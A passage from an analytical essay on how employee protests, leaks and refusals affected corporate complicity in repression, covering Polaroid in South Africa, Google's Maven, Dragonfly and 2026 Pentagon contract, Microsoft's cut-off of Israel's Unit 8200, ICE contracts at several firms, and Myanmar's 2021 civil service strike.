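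Naidoo's information went first to the American Committee on Africa, an activist group in New York, and then to Robert Lenzner, a reporter at The Boston Globe. Lenzner published the story only in November 1977, and it is unclear why publication took two years. Polaroid sent investigators to South Africa, who confirmed that Frank & Hirsch had been hiding its sales to the government. The distributor had billed the sales through a drugstore in Johannesburg and delivered the goods directly to government agencies in unmarked cartons and vehicles. On 21 November Polaroid announced it would end all business with South Africa. GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa* records that Polaroid's managers denied having known about the sales.

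The leak depended on access to a filing tray, not on technical skill. It was damaging because the protesters had pushed Polaroid in 1971 to publicly forbid film sales to the Bantu Reference Bureau. Before then, such sales would have been ordinary business for Frank & Hirsch. After the ban, one delivery note was enough to show that Polaroid's experiment had failed on its own terms. Neither the protest nor the leak would probably have forced the company out by itself. Polaroid stayed in South Africa for six years after the protest, and without the ban the note would have revealed little that the company had not already admitted.

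Events in South Africa also made it harder for Polaroid to stay. The Black activist Steve Biko died in September 1977 after police mistreated him in custody. The government then banned even moderate Black organisations, including the education association through which Polaroid had donated money. By late November the company had lost the main partner in its experiment and its defence against critics. By leaving, it gave up less than $5 million in annual sales.

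### The passbook system's own failures

The campaign led Polaroid to restrict its sales, pay for the experiment and finally give up the market. How much the 1971 ban reduced the government's film supply is much less certain, because nobody has established how much Frank & Hirsch sold in secret. Its roundabout billing suggests that the ban made the sales harder but did not stop them.

There is no sign that the campaign slowed the passbook system. By Polaroid's own estimates, at least four-fifths of the photographs were made without its products. Applicants could go to a commercial studio, and the government had cameras from other suppliers. *Southern Africa* noted that even after November 1977, Polaroid had not told its distributors in other countries to refuse South African customers. A complete halt to Polaroid film would have inconvenienced offices that depended on it, but they had plenty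 of substitutes.

The fingerprint collection was a serious technical weakness in the passbook system. Breckenridge (2002), in *From Hubris to Chaos*, describes how officials set up the Central Reference Bureau in the early 1950s to hold a single file on every Black adult. A photograph could show that a book belonged to the person carrying it. But someone with an inconvenient record could destroy the book and apply for another under a new name, and only a search of the fingerprint files would reveal that the same person had applied twice.

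These searches needed experts, and an expert could reliably process no more than 30 sets of prints a day. In June 1952 an official calculated that the bureau would need 66 experts just to keep up with the young people who turned sixteen, and at least ten more for court cases and investigations. He did not work out how many it would take to process the existing population, which included 2.5 million adult men and about as many women. In July 1953 mobile teams registered 80,000 workers, enough to occupy about 120 experts full time that month. The bureau was short of staff almost from the start, partly because apartheid had created so many new government jobs that the department struggled to fill them.

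Breckenridge calls the passbook "a complete failure" in nearly every respect, by which he mainly means that it failed as a central system of identification. It served the government well in other ways. The police liked it because they could check one book without asking questions, and tax collection rose by about £300,000 in the first months. Black South Africans made the bureau's work harder by forging or altering passbooks and reporting large numbers of them lost. The police still made mass arrests, because a policeman needed only to see that a stamp or signature was missing.

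This shortage of technical staff did not result from refusals, but it limited the bureau more than anything Polaroid's employees did. The ID-2 could have made the books faster to produce and harder to forge, but it would not have solved the shortage, because the bureau would still have needed people to compare the fingerprints.

### The effect on divestment

The campaign probably influenced other companies and American universities most. Hunter has said that she and Williams organised the world's first boycott against South Africa, and that it led to the divestment movement, which pressed companies to leave the country and investors to sell their shares in those that stayed. Calling it the first boycott goes too far, since the United Nations called for economic sanctions throughout the 1960s. There is more support for her claim about divestment. *The World Is Watching*, a history of the affair,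 argues that Polaroid's experiment led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired student divestment campaigns at Harvard and elsewhere. Democracy Now!'s *Polaroid & Apartheid* (2013) adds that the boycott campaign later expanded to General Motors and Barclays Bank.

The experiment also gave companies a respectable reason to stay. The US State Department recommended Polaroid's approach to the more than 350 American corporations in South Africa. In March 1977 twelve large companies signed the Reverend Leon Sullivan's principles on the fair treatment of their workers there, which were modelled partly on Polaroid's programme. Polaroid withdrew eight months later, and defenders of this approach lost their best-known example.

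## Google, 2018 to 2026: Project Maven, Dragonfly and the later reversal

In 2018 Google promised to give up its Project Maven military contract two months after thousands of its employees signed a letter against it, whereas Polaroid took seven years to leave South Africa after its workers first protested. The same year, a leak exposed Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, which the company later abandoned. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and in April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

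### Project Maven and the staff letter

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, started Project Maven, which used software to mark people, vehicles and other objects in the footage so that analysts knew where to look. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup only $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video for the first demonstration. More than half of the early versions' detections were wrong, and special forces in Somalia disconnected the software.

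Google began working on Maven in late 2017, and the public learned of it from news reports in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees then signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and never build "warfare technology". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* quotes their warning that the contract would hurt Google's ability to compete for talent. Several employees resigned. Managers said the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). On 1 June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

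The staff probably caused Google to withdraw, with help from the reporters who had told them about the contract. The signers were fewer than one in twenty of Google's 88,000 employees, and most of them kept working, but the resignations made the warning about talent believable. There is also no obvious other explanation, since the Pentagon still wanted the work and Google's executives had hoped for more of it.

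### Who did the work after Google

Google's withdrawal did not end the use of the algorithms it had already built. They supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Kraus writes that the Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. This lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work. Google also told its staff in 2019 that the firm taking over the contract would run some of the work on ordinary Google cloud servers.

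No single company replaced Google. Microsoft and Amazon also worked on Maven. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson questions the common claim that Palantir, a data-analysis company, was Google's successor, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing. Palantir's main contribution also differed from Google's. In 2018 it began building the platform that became the Maven Smart System, which displayed Maven's detections alongside other intelligence.

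In 2022 an American army corps used the Maven system to pass possible targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 in one day. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract by $795 million (DefenseScoop, 2025), and in March 2026 it made the system a permanent programme with its own budget line. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

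Google's departure did the Pentagon some harm. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal documents and interviews with officials, described a department "reeling from being spurned" and unsure how to win over Silicon Valley. Nobody has established how much time Maven lost. It spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year Google decided to leave, so a long delay at that stage is unlikely.

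### Dragonfly and the privacy reviewers

Dragonfly was Google's code name for a search app that its engineers began building for China in early 2017. Google had run a censored search service there from 2006 to 2010, then closed it, citing censorship and the hacking of activists' email accounts. The new app would have removed banned websites such as Wikipedia from its results and blocked searches for thousands of terms, including "human rights". It would also have linked each person's searches to their phone number and tracked their location. A Chinese partner was to house the system, probably in Beijing or Shanghai, so the authorities could easily have found out who had searched for what.

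Only a few hundred employees knew about the project. One of them, the senior engineer Yonatan Zunger, reviewed its effect on privacy. He warned in his report that the Chinese state would expect Google to function as part of its policing and surveillance. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes how Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, tried to reduce the review to a formality. Senior executives finally met to discuss it in June 2017, but nobody told Zunger, so he missed the meeting. He soon left for another job, and work on the project continued.

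In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, using internal documents and sources, including an insider who objected to the project on moral grounds. About 1,400 employees complained in a letter, published by Gizmodo, that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. In November a smaller group publicly called on Google to cancel the project, and TechRadar's *Google employees call for end to China Project Dragonfly* reported 407 signatures.

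Google's privacy team also learned from the leak that Dragonfly's engineers had been collecting people's searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory. Google owned the site, which passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's leading search engine. The engineers looked up which websites Google would return for each search, checked whether China's censorship system blocked those sites, and compiled a list of thousands to remove. The project's managers had kept this from the privacy team, although Google's rules required the team to review any such use of people's searches.

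Members of the team confronted the executives in charge, and Google barred the engineers from using the data. The engineers then had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were a poor guide to what people in China search for. Google later moved several groups of engineers to other work. By December 2018 the dispute had effectively ended the project, according to two insiders quoted in The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018).

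### What else could have stopped Dragonfly

Google needed Beijing's approval to launch the app and had not obtained it. Managers told staff that the main obstacle was the trade war between the United States and China, because it had slowed the negotiations. In July 2018 Beaumont assured his team that Chinese officials otherwise favoured Google's return, but he had an obvious interest in sounding confident. BetaNews' *Google kills off its censored Chinese search engine, Project Dragonfly* notes that China denied working with Google on a search tool. Dragonfly might therefore never have launched even if nobody had leaked it.

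American politicians added to the pressure. A group of senators from both parties called Dragonfly "deeply troubling", and Vice-President Mike Pence demanded that Google end it. *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, reports that Google vice-president Karan Bhatia told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project. It is unclear when work stopped. TechSpot (2019) reported that employees who suspected it was continuing had noticed about 900 changes to the project's code between December and February, but Google called their suspicions "wholly inaccurate speculation".

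The trade war explains why Google had not launched the app, but not why its engineers lost their data. In July 2018 Google's head of search had told the engineers to be ready to launch the app at short notice in case relations with China improved. Because of the privacy team, they were no longer ready, at least for a time. The critical press coverage and the politicians then gave Google good reasons not to get the app ready again.

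This account depends heavily on anonymous employees who spoke to the outlet that had published the leak, and Google declined to comment. If it is accurate, the reviewers had more direct influence on the work than the 1,400 people who signed the letter, because company rules gave them authority over the data. But they could not use this authority until they learned from the leak what was happening.

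### Why only one of the projects ended

For Project Maven, the Pentagon wanted software that could recognise objects in video. Several companies could supply it, so Google's refusal changed who did the work. Dragonfly was an adaptation of Google's own search engine, so no other contractor could build it once Google stopped.

Baidu, however, already offered Chinese users censored search under the same laws, and companies operating in China had to hand over user data to the security agencies on request. The end of Dragonfly kept Google from becoming another source of such data, and Beijing could not point to the world's largest search company as a willing partner in censorship, but there is no evidence that it weakened censorship or surveillance in China.

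### The AI principles of 2018 and their revision

After the Maven protest, Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons meant mainly to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The company continued to offer the military other services, such as cybersecurity and training, but in 2018 it dropped its bid for a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes that decision to the principles.

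On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Demis Hassabis, who then ran its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He has defended working with governments as a way to help democratic values prevail, and later told staff that the principles had not changed. Turner, a research scientist at the laboratory, replied that a company that decides each case by weighing benefits against harms has made no commitment in advance.

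When Google signed its next large military contract, fourteen months after the revision, its employees were at a disadvantage because they could no longer hold the company to a rule against weapons work. In 1977, by contrast, a single delivery note had embarrassed Polaroid because it recorded a sale the company had publicly banned.

### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic, a rival AI company, refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Turner tried to keep Google from signing. He thought Google could easily ignore a hundred ordinary engineers resigning, but not a few stars who would be hard to replace.

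He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Dean publicly signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean threatened to leave. Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for binding limits and an internal review body. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment.

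In March 2026 The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 and might back out again. The court brief added to their doubts. Their reluctance may have slowed the deal, but news that Google had signed came less than six weeks later.

Shortly before the signing, more than 600 employees had sent a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified work. About twenty directors and vice-presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

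The contract says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto lawful uses and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

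Nolan's interviews suggest several reasons the protest had less effect than the one in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists they once used to organise. A researcher at the laboratory said many colleagues did not know about the contract because the company had never clearly told them. Refusing had also become riskier for Google, which had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers, and on 1 May it named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports.

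### Resignations after the contract

Several people, including Turner, left after Google had signed the contract. In June a Google director resigned, accusing management of having "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the contract. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes it as part of a wider upheaval at the laboratory, during which Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Dean left more than three months after the signing, too late for the threat of losing him to improve the terms.

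In October the researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned, saying that Google had too little oversight of how the military used its AI. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left later that month. She had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, which she described to Breese as "building the nice face of the devil" (*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026). She also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel. She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became known in April, using sick leave and holidays (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). Her refusal took skilled work away from Google, but the Pentagon did not need her grid research.

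Liguori spoke publicly even though she understood her contract to bar her from criticising Google for life. Breese credits her with helping to force the company to reverse its policy of gagging former staff. That could make it easier for others to speak out, but none of these departures is known to have led Google to change the Pentagon contract. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and protects employees who raise concerns from retaliation, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews.

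Google has still turned down some military work. Turner writes that it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. Such a review is possible when a contract states its purpose, but much harder when the customer may use a general-purpose system for anything lawful, on classified networks that Google's staff cannot see.

### Is refusing defence work a check on repression?

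Supporters of military AI deny that the Maven protest restrained repression. The Pentagon answers to an elected government, and Maven's best-known early success was helping Ukraine defend itself against an invasion. On this view, engineers who refuse such work substitute their own judgement for the voters' and may leave democracies weaker than China. Critics also thought Google was inconsistent to give up American government contracts while trying to return to the Chinese market (TechNode, 2019).

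Some members of the Maven team go further and say the refusal led to deaths. One argued that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have survived if resistance at Google had not delayed AI for military drone cameras. That claim is hard to test. Maven played no part in the strike, and Google's algorithms stayed in use until at least 2019, so the protest can account for only part of any delay. More accurate software might spare civilians who would otherwise be mistaken for fighters, but faster targeting can also lead commanders to order more strikes.

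The objection is strongest for Maven in 2018. Finding targets for a foreign war can be wrong without being repression, and most of the signers objected to war, not to the persecution of civilians. The objection is weaker for Dragonfly, which would have helped a one-party state censor its citizens and trace their searches. The 2026 contract falls somewhere between these cases because it covers much more than drone video. American agencies can already buy commercial data about people's lives and use AI to combine it into detailed profiles. Legal experts told Nolan that current law allows this, so a contract for "any lawful purpose" would allow it too.

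## Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir: protests over military and immigration systems

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli military intelligence unit had reportedly used to store and analyse Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acted after a leak and more than a year of staff protest, and by then the unit had reportedly moved its recordings elsewhere. Google had let its Maven contract expire in 2019, whereas Microsoft withdrew services from a customer during a war. Most other protests at American technology companies over military and immigration contracts since 2018 did not end the work.

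### Storing a population's phone calls

In August 2025, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It described how Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

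The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, wanted to store everyone's calls, because many of the attackers in a wave of stabbings in 2015 had been unknown to the security services. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, late in 2021, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure for the unit. With enough storage for millions of people's calls, officers no longer had to choose in advance whom to record. They could replay the old calls of someone who had only just come to their attention.

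By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

The Israeli military says it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and acts within international law to counter terrorism. Several of the reporters' sources said the recordings had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Others said that officers who wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good reason searched the recordings for an excuse, and three said the unit had used them to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft later confirmed from its own business records that the defence ministry had used its storage in the Netherlands and its AI services, which is hard to reconcile with the military's statement that Microsoft had never stored or processed its data.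 Microsoft never looked at the contents, so the claims about arrests and airstrikes still rest on anonymous sources.

### Why Microsoft acted

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, had been demanding since 2024 that the company end its contracts with the Israeli military. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) responded to staff concerns by reporting that a first review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company defended its work for Israel's defense ministry as ordinary business under its usual terms, apart from limited emergency help in finding hostages after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

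The Institute for Human Rights and Business writes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that this review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that a later inquiry examined whether staff in Tel Aviv had felt torn between Microsoft and the military. If they kept quiet out of loyalty to the military, they protected the surveillance project by withholding information from their employer.

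The newspapers published their investigation on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, saying that the report contained "additional and precise allegations". Protesters then camped at its headquarters, and on 26 August seven people occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Police arrested all seven. Five were former employees or outside activists, according to Calcalist. Microsoft dismissed the other two, along with two more employees who had joined the protests, according to Dawn. It cited safety concerns and serious breaches of its policies.

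The leak probably did the most to change Microsoft's decision. The staff campaign had already led to one review, which found nothing, and the occupation came after the second review had begun. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that the company could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, so an employee may also have contributed by leaking the documents.

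Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer and an organiser of the campaign, told KIRO 7 that the decision was proof that "direct action works" (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026). The protests may have made Microsoft act faster or go further, but their clearest contribution came earlier, when they pushed the company into publicly denying any breach of its terms. Those terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so when the leak appeared, Microsoft had to either enforce its own rule or explain why it would not, a choice similar to the one Polaroid had faced in 1977.

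The protesters are not known to have withheld any work that Unit 8200 needed. LeadDev lists the four dismissed employees as two software engineers, a senior escalation engineer and a product manager. These job titles don't suggest that the unit depended on their work.

Investors had started to press Microsoft before the leak. According to *Risky Business*, a paper supporting their proposal, 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in shares asked on 1 July for a report on how well the company prevented customers from abusing its products. Their stake was tiny in a company worth more than $3 trillion. The proposal was voted down in December, too late to influence the September decision, but by Microsoft's count it received 26 per cent of the vote, a substantial minority. GeekWire reported that a leading adviser to shareholders had backed the proposal, while an investment adviser affiliated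 with the Anti-Defamation League had linked it to the movement to boycott Israel.

European law gave Microsoft another reason to act. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that human rights laws in Europe might lead courts to restrict cloud services there. This risk became much more serious after newspapers reported what was on the Dutch servers.

### What Unit 8200 lost

In the seven weeks between the newspaper reports and Microsoft's decision, Unit 8200 hurriedly moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Extracts from the Guardian's reporting, published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, name Amazon's cloud as the planned destination. Neither Amazon nor the military would comment. The reporters had to publish what they knew to get Microsoft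 to act, but publishing it also warned the unit.

Military officials told Israeli newspapers that they had backed up the data and that the cut-off had not damaged operations (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*), but they had good reason to play down any harm. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost Microsoft's large-scale processing and AI analysis tools, and that moving to another provider would take time. Software built closely around Azure would also need changes before it could run elsewhere. The decision therefore probably made the surveillance more expensive and disrupted it for a while, but there is no evidence that the surveillance ended.

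It is unclear how easily the unit could have done without a commercial cloud supplier. One source told +972 Magazine that buying its own servers would have cost the unit significantly less than using Microsoft's, but others said the recordings were too large for military servers alone.

Microsoft kept most of its other business with the ministry. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups asked it to suspend everything that contributed to abuses. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, confirms that the company still supplies software, cloud computing and AI, including translation. Microsoft also promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, and had already opened a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. Later that month a worker at one of its data centres in northern Italy resigned and emailed thousands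 of colleagues, accusing the company of complicity in genocide (Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft*).

The investigation also led to the departure of Microsoft Israel's head, Alon Haimovich, and several other managers. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the defence ministry was likely to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale. If so, Microsoft's stricter rules helped send the military to suppliers that had accepted looser terms.

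Berger thinks companies may be the only outsiders able to restrain intelligence agencies, since courts tend to defer to governments on security. But he warns that a company could cut off a lawful and justified programme, and that agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers. An agency that builds its own cloud no longer has to worry about Microsoft's terms of service, employees or shareholders.

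### Project Nimbus

Israel had protected itself against such a cut-off in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it awarded to Google and Amazon in 2021 to supply the government, including the military, with cloud computing. Google says the contract is for ordinary ministry work on its commercial cloud and that users must follow its terms of service. But *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (The Intercept, 2024) reports that, under the contract documents, only an "adjusted" version of those terms applies and the government may "make any use of any service" in the catalogue.

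In December 2020, before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers warned executives that Google would have to accept the contract without negotiation and that Israel could change it unilaterally. The adjusted terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what they still prohibit. Globes reports, citing people in the industry, that Google and Amazon would find it hard to cancel the contract.

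On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins of nearly ten hours at Google's offices in New York and California. They said the Israeli military was using Nimbus to kill people in Gaza, which Google denied. Google fired 28 people (Alba and Love, 2024) and later fired more. According to the complaint to the US labour board, described by KXLF, Google had fired or placed on leave about 50 people, though accounts often say that it dismissed all of them.

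The Nimbus contract continued. The digital rights group EFF wrote to both companies in late 2024 and found more than a year and a half later that neither had taken meaningful action. A leak like the one at Microsoft might also have less effect on Nimbus. The leaked Microsoft documents pointed to a breach of the company's terms, while the Nimbus papers suggest that Israel may already have permission for many of the uses the protesters object to.

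### From the registry pledge to immigration enforcement

In the United States, the debate began over a database of Muslims that did not exist but that Donald Trump had spoken of favourably during his 2016 campaign. In December, a month after he won the election, technology workers published the Never Again pledge, which nearly 3,000 people signed. They promised not to help the government build databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin, and to resign rather than comply if their employers ordered them to. They cited IBM's punch-card business in Nazi Germany as a warning.

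Trump's first administration never ordered such a registry, so the signers never had to act on their pledge. The pledge may have discouraged companies from offering to build one, but there is no evidence that it changed the government's plans. In January 2017 Trump instead barred most travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. Border officials could enforce this order by checking passports and visas, without a new database.

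The next protests concerned systems already in use at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally and also investigates smuggling and child exploitation. In 2018, while the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border, more than a hundred Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $19.4 million contract with ICE. Nadella condemned the separations but said the contract covered only email, calendars and document management. In January, however, Microsoft had suggested that Azure could help ICE with facial recognition. Microsoft kept the contract. Trump stopped most of the separations after a much wider public outcry.

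GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts and manages software code, faced similar demands in 2019 over an ICE licence worth about $200,000. Its chief executive called the sum financially insignificant and promised $500,000 to groups helping immigrants. Several employees resigned, but GitHub renewed the licence. ICE ran the product on its own machines, so it could probably have kept using its copy for some time even if GitHub had stopped selling to it.

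In September 2019, Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, learned that Chef was selling to ICE and deleted code he had written that many of its customers relied on. Some of their systems stopped working, but Chef restored the code from a copy within hours. Its chief executive at first defended the sale, then announced a few days later that Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE and the border agency. Because the disruption was so brief, the publicity and the objections of Chef's own staff probably mattered more than the disruption itself.

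In June 2018, Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir, the data company that also worked on Maven. That autumn, Bezos said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the military. Amazon did not suspend police use of its facial recognition until June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and the suspension did not affect Amazon's hosting of Palantir.

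### Palantir

Palantir had supplied ICE with a case management system since 2014. The system combines records from many databases, so an agent can see a person's addresses, relatives, vehicles and border crossings in one place. Palantir long said that it worked for the agency's criminal investigators and not for its deportation officers. But an ICE document from 2017 shows that agents used the system in an operation against relatives who had taken in unaccompanied migrant children.

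In 2019 more than 200 Palantir employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Alex Karp, raising concerns about the company's immigration enforcement contract. He renewed it, arguing that elected officials, not engineers in Silicon Valley, should decide immigration policy.

In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir another $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system to help officers choose whom to deport and to track who has left the country. ICE justified awarding the work without competition by saying that no other supplier could deliver it in time. This suggests that Palantir's engineers were hard to replace, at least in the short term, so a large group of them could probably have delayed the system by refusing to build it. There is no public evidence that such a group refused. Thirteen former employees condemned the company's work for the Trump administration that May, but they could no longer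 refuse to do it.

Palantir's staff may be less likely to refuse than Microsoft's because the company has always advertised its work for soldiers, spies and police. People with strong objections can choose not to apply, and Alex Karp, the chief executive, has said he expects some employees to leave over the company's positions. Much of the selection at Palantir therefore happens through people's own choices about where to work, whereas the Stasi deliberately screened its engineers.

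In January 2026 federal immigration agents shot and killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. Hundreds of technology workers then signed an open letter asking their chief executives to cancel contracts with ICE and press the White House to withdraw its agents from American cities. Hundreds of Google employees sent their own letter in February. The administration says it is enforcing laws passed by Congress and giving priority to dangerous criminals. Palantir employees questioned the ICE contract on internal message boards, and managers defended it as a way to make enforcement more precise. Better data could prevent some mistaken arrests, but it also lets the same number of agents find more people.

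### Did a weaker job market reduce staff leverage?

A warning that a contract will put off talented recruits, like the one in the Maven letter, is less persuasive when many qualified people are looking for work. The tracker Layoffs.fyi counted about 165,000 job cuts at technology companies in 2022 and more than 260,000 in 2023, and Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025. Dismissal is especially serious for employees on the main American visa for skilled workers, who usually have only 60 days to find a new job before they must leave the country.

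The timing of the dismissals only weakly supports this explanation. Thousands of people signed the Maven letter in 2018 and Google did not fire them for it, whereas it fired dozens over Nimbus in 2024. But the 2024 protesters occupied offices, which companies punish more readily than letters in any job market. Google had also dismissed activists in late 2019, when programmers were still in great demand. The US labour board accused it of firing some of them for protesting against its work with the border agency, according to Fortune (2021). Google denied wrongdoing and settled with one of them.

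Staff had not won many victories in a strong job market either. Microsoft, GitHub and Palantir all kept their ICE contracts in 2018 and 2019, but Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 in 2025, a few months after its largest layoffs in years. Layoffs probably made employees more afraid to protest, as organisers at several companies say. But these outcomes depended more on whether the employer had an enforceable rule and whether someone could prove that a customer had broken it.

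A fairer test would compare similar protests at the same company before and after 2022, or compare staff who have scarce skills with staff who don't. Leading AI researchers could still choose between employers while ordinary programmers struggled to find work. If the job market were the main constraint on protesters, these researchers should have won more concessions than their colleagues, but Google signed its 2026 Pentagon contract despite their objections.

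## Myanmar after the 2021 coup and Russia after the 2022 invasion

Unlike most of the American technology workers who protested against military and immigration contracts, a large part of Myanmar's civil service stopped work after the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The strike, known as the Civil Disobedience Movement, emptied hospitals and halted trains, but it did not remove the generals, who expanded their surveillance of phones and the internet. Russia also expanded its internet controls after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, although tens of thousands of its technology workers left the country that year.

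### The strike against the coup

Estimates of the number of strikers differ widely. *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2023) counts tens of thousands of civil servants, while *The Centrality of the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) in Myanmar's Post-Coup Era* (2021) counts hundreds of thousands. The highest figure comes from the UN's rapporteur on Myanmar, who said in late February 2021 that three-quarters of state employees were on strike (Khoo Thwe, *Public sector strike shakes military junta*, 2021). The state employed roughly a million people, so that would mean about 750,000 strikers. Some of the difference is probably due to timing, since early counts include people who later went back to work.

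A university lecturer quoted in The Jakarta Post (2021) made an argument much like Gene Sharp's. She said that the military had to prove it could govern, and that its plan would fail if civil servants did not work. By then public hospitals were deserted, government offices were dark and trains were not leaving the stations. *'Silent revolution': Myanmar workers strike to force junta's hand* (2021) also lists bank employees, engineers, customs officers and dockers among the strikers.

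Bank staff had unusual leverage because employers could not easily pay wages while branches were shut. People were still queuing for cash in May. Some power company staff also went on strike, and many households stopped paying their electricity bills. This cost the state money but did not cut off the army's electricity. It is unclear how quickly most other services recovered.

The army responded with force and dismissals. Police arrested people at night, and in March security forces drove striking railway workers and their families out of state housing in Yangon. By early April the crackdown on protests had killed about 550 people, some of them strikers. In May the national teachers' federation said the authorities had suspended more than 125,000 school teachers. The army could dismiss teachers much faster than anyone could train new ones, so schools probably suffered long after the strike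 weakened.

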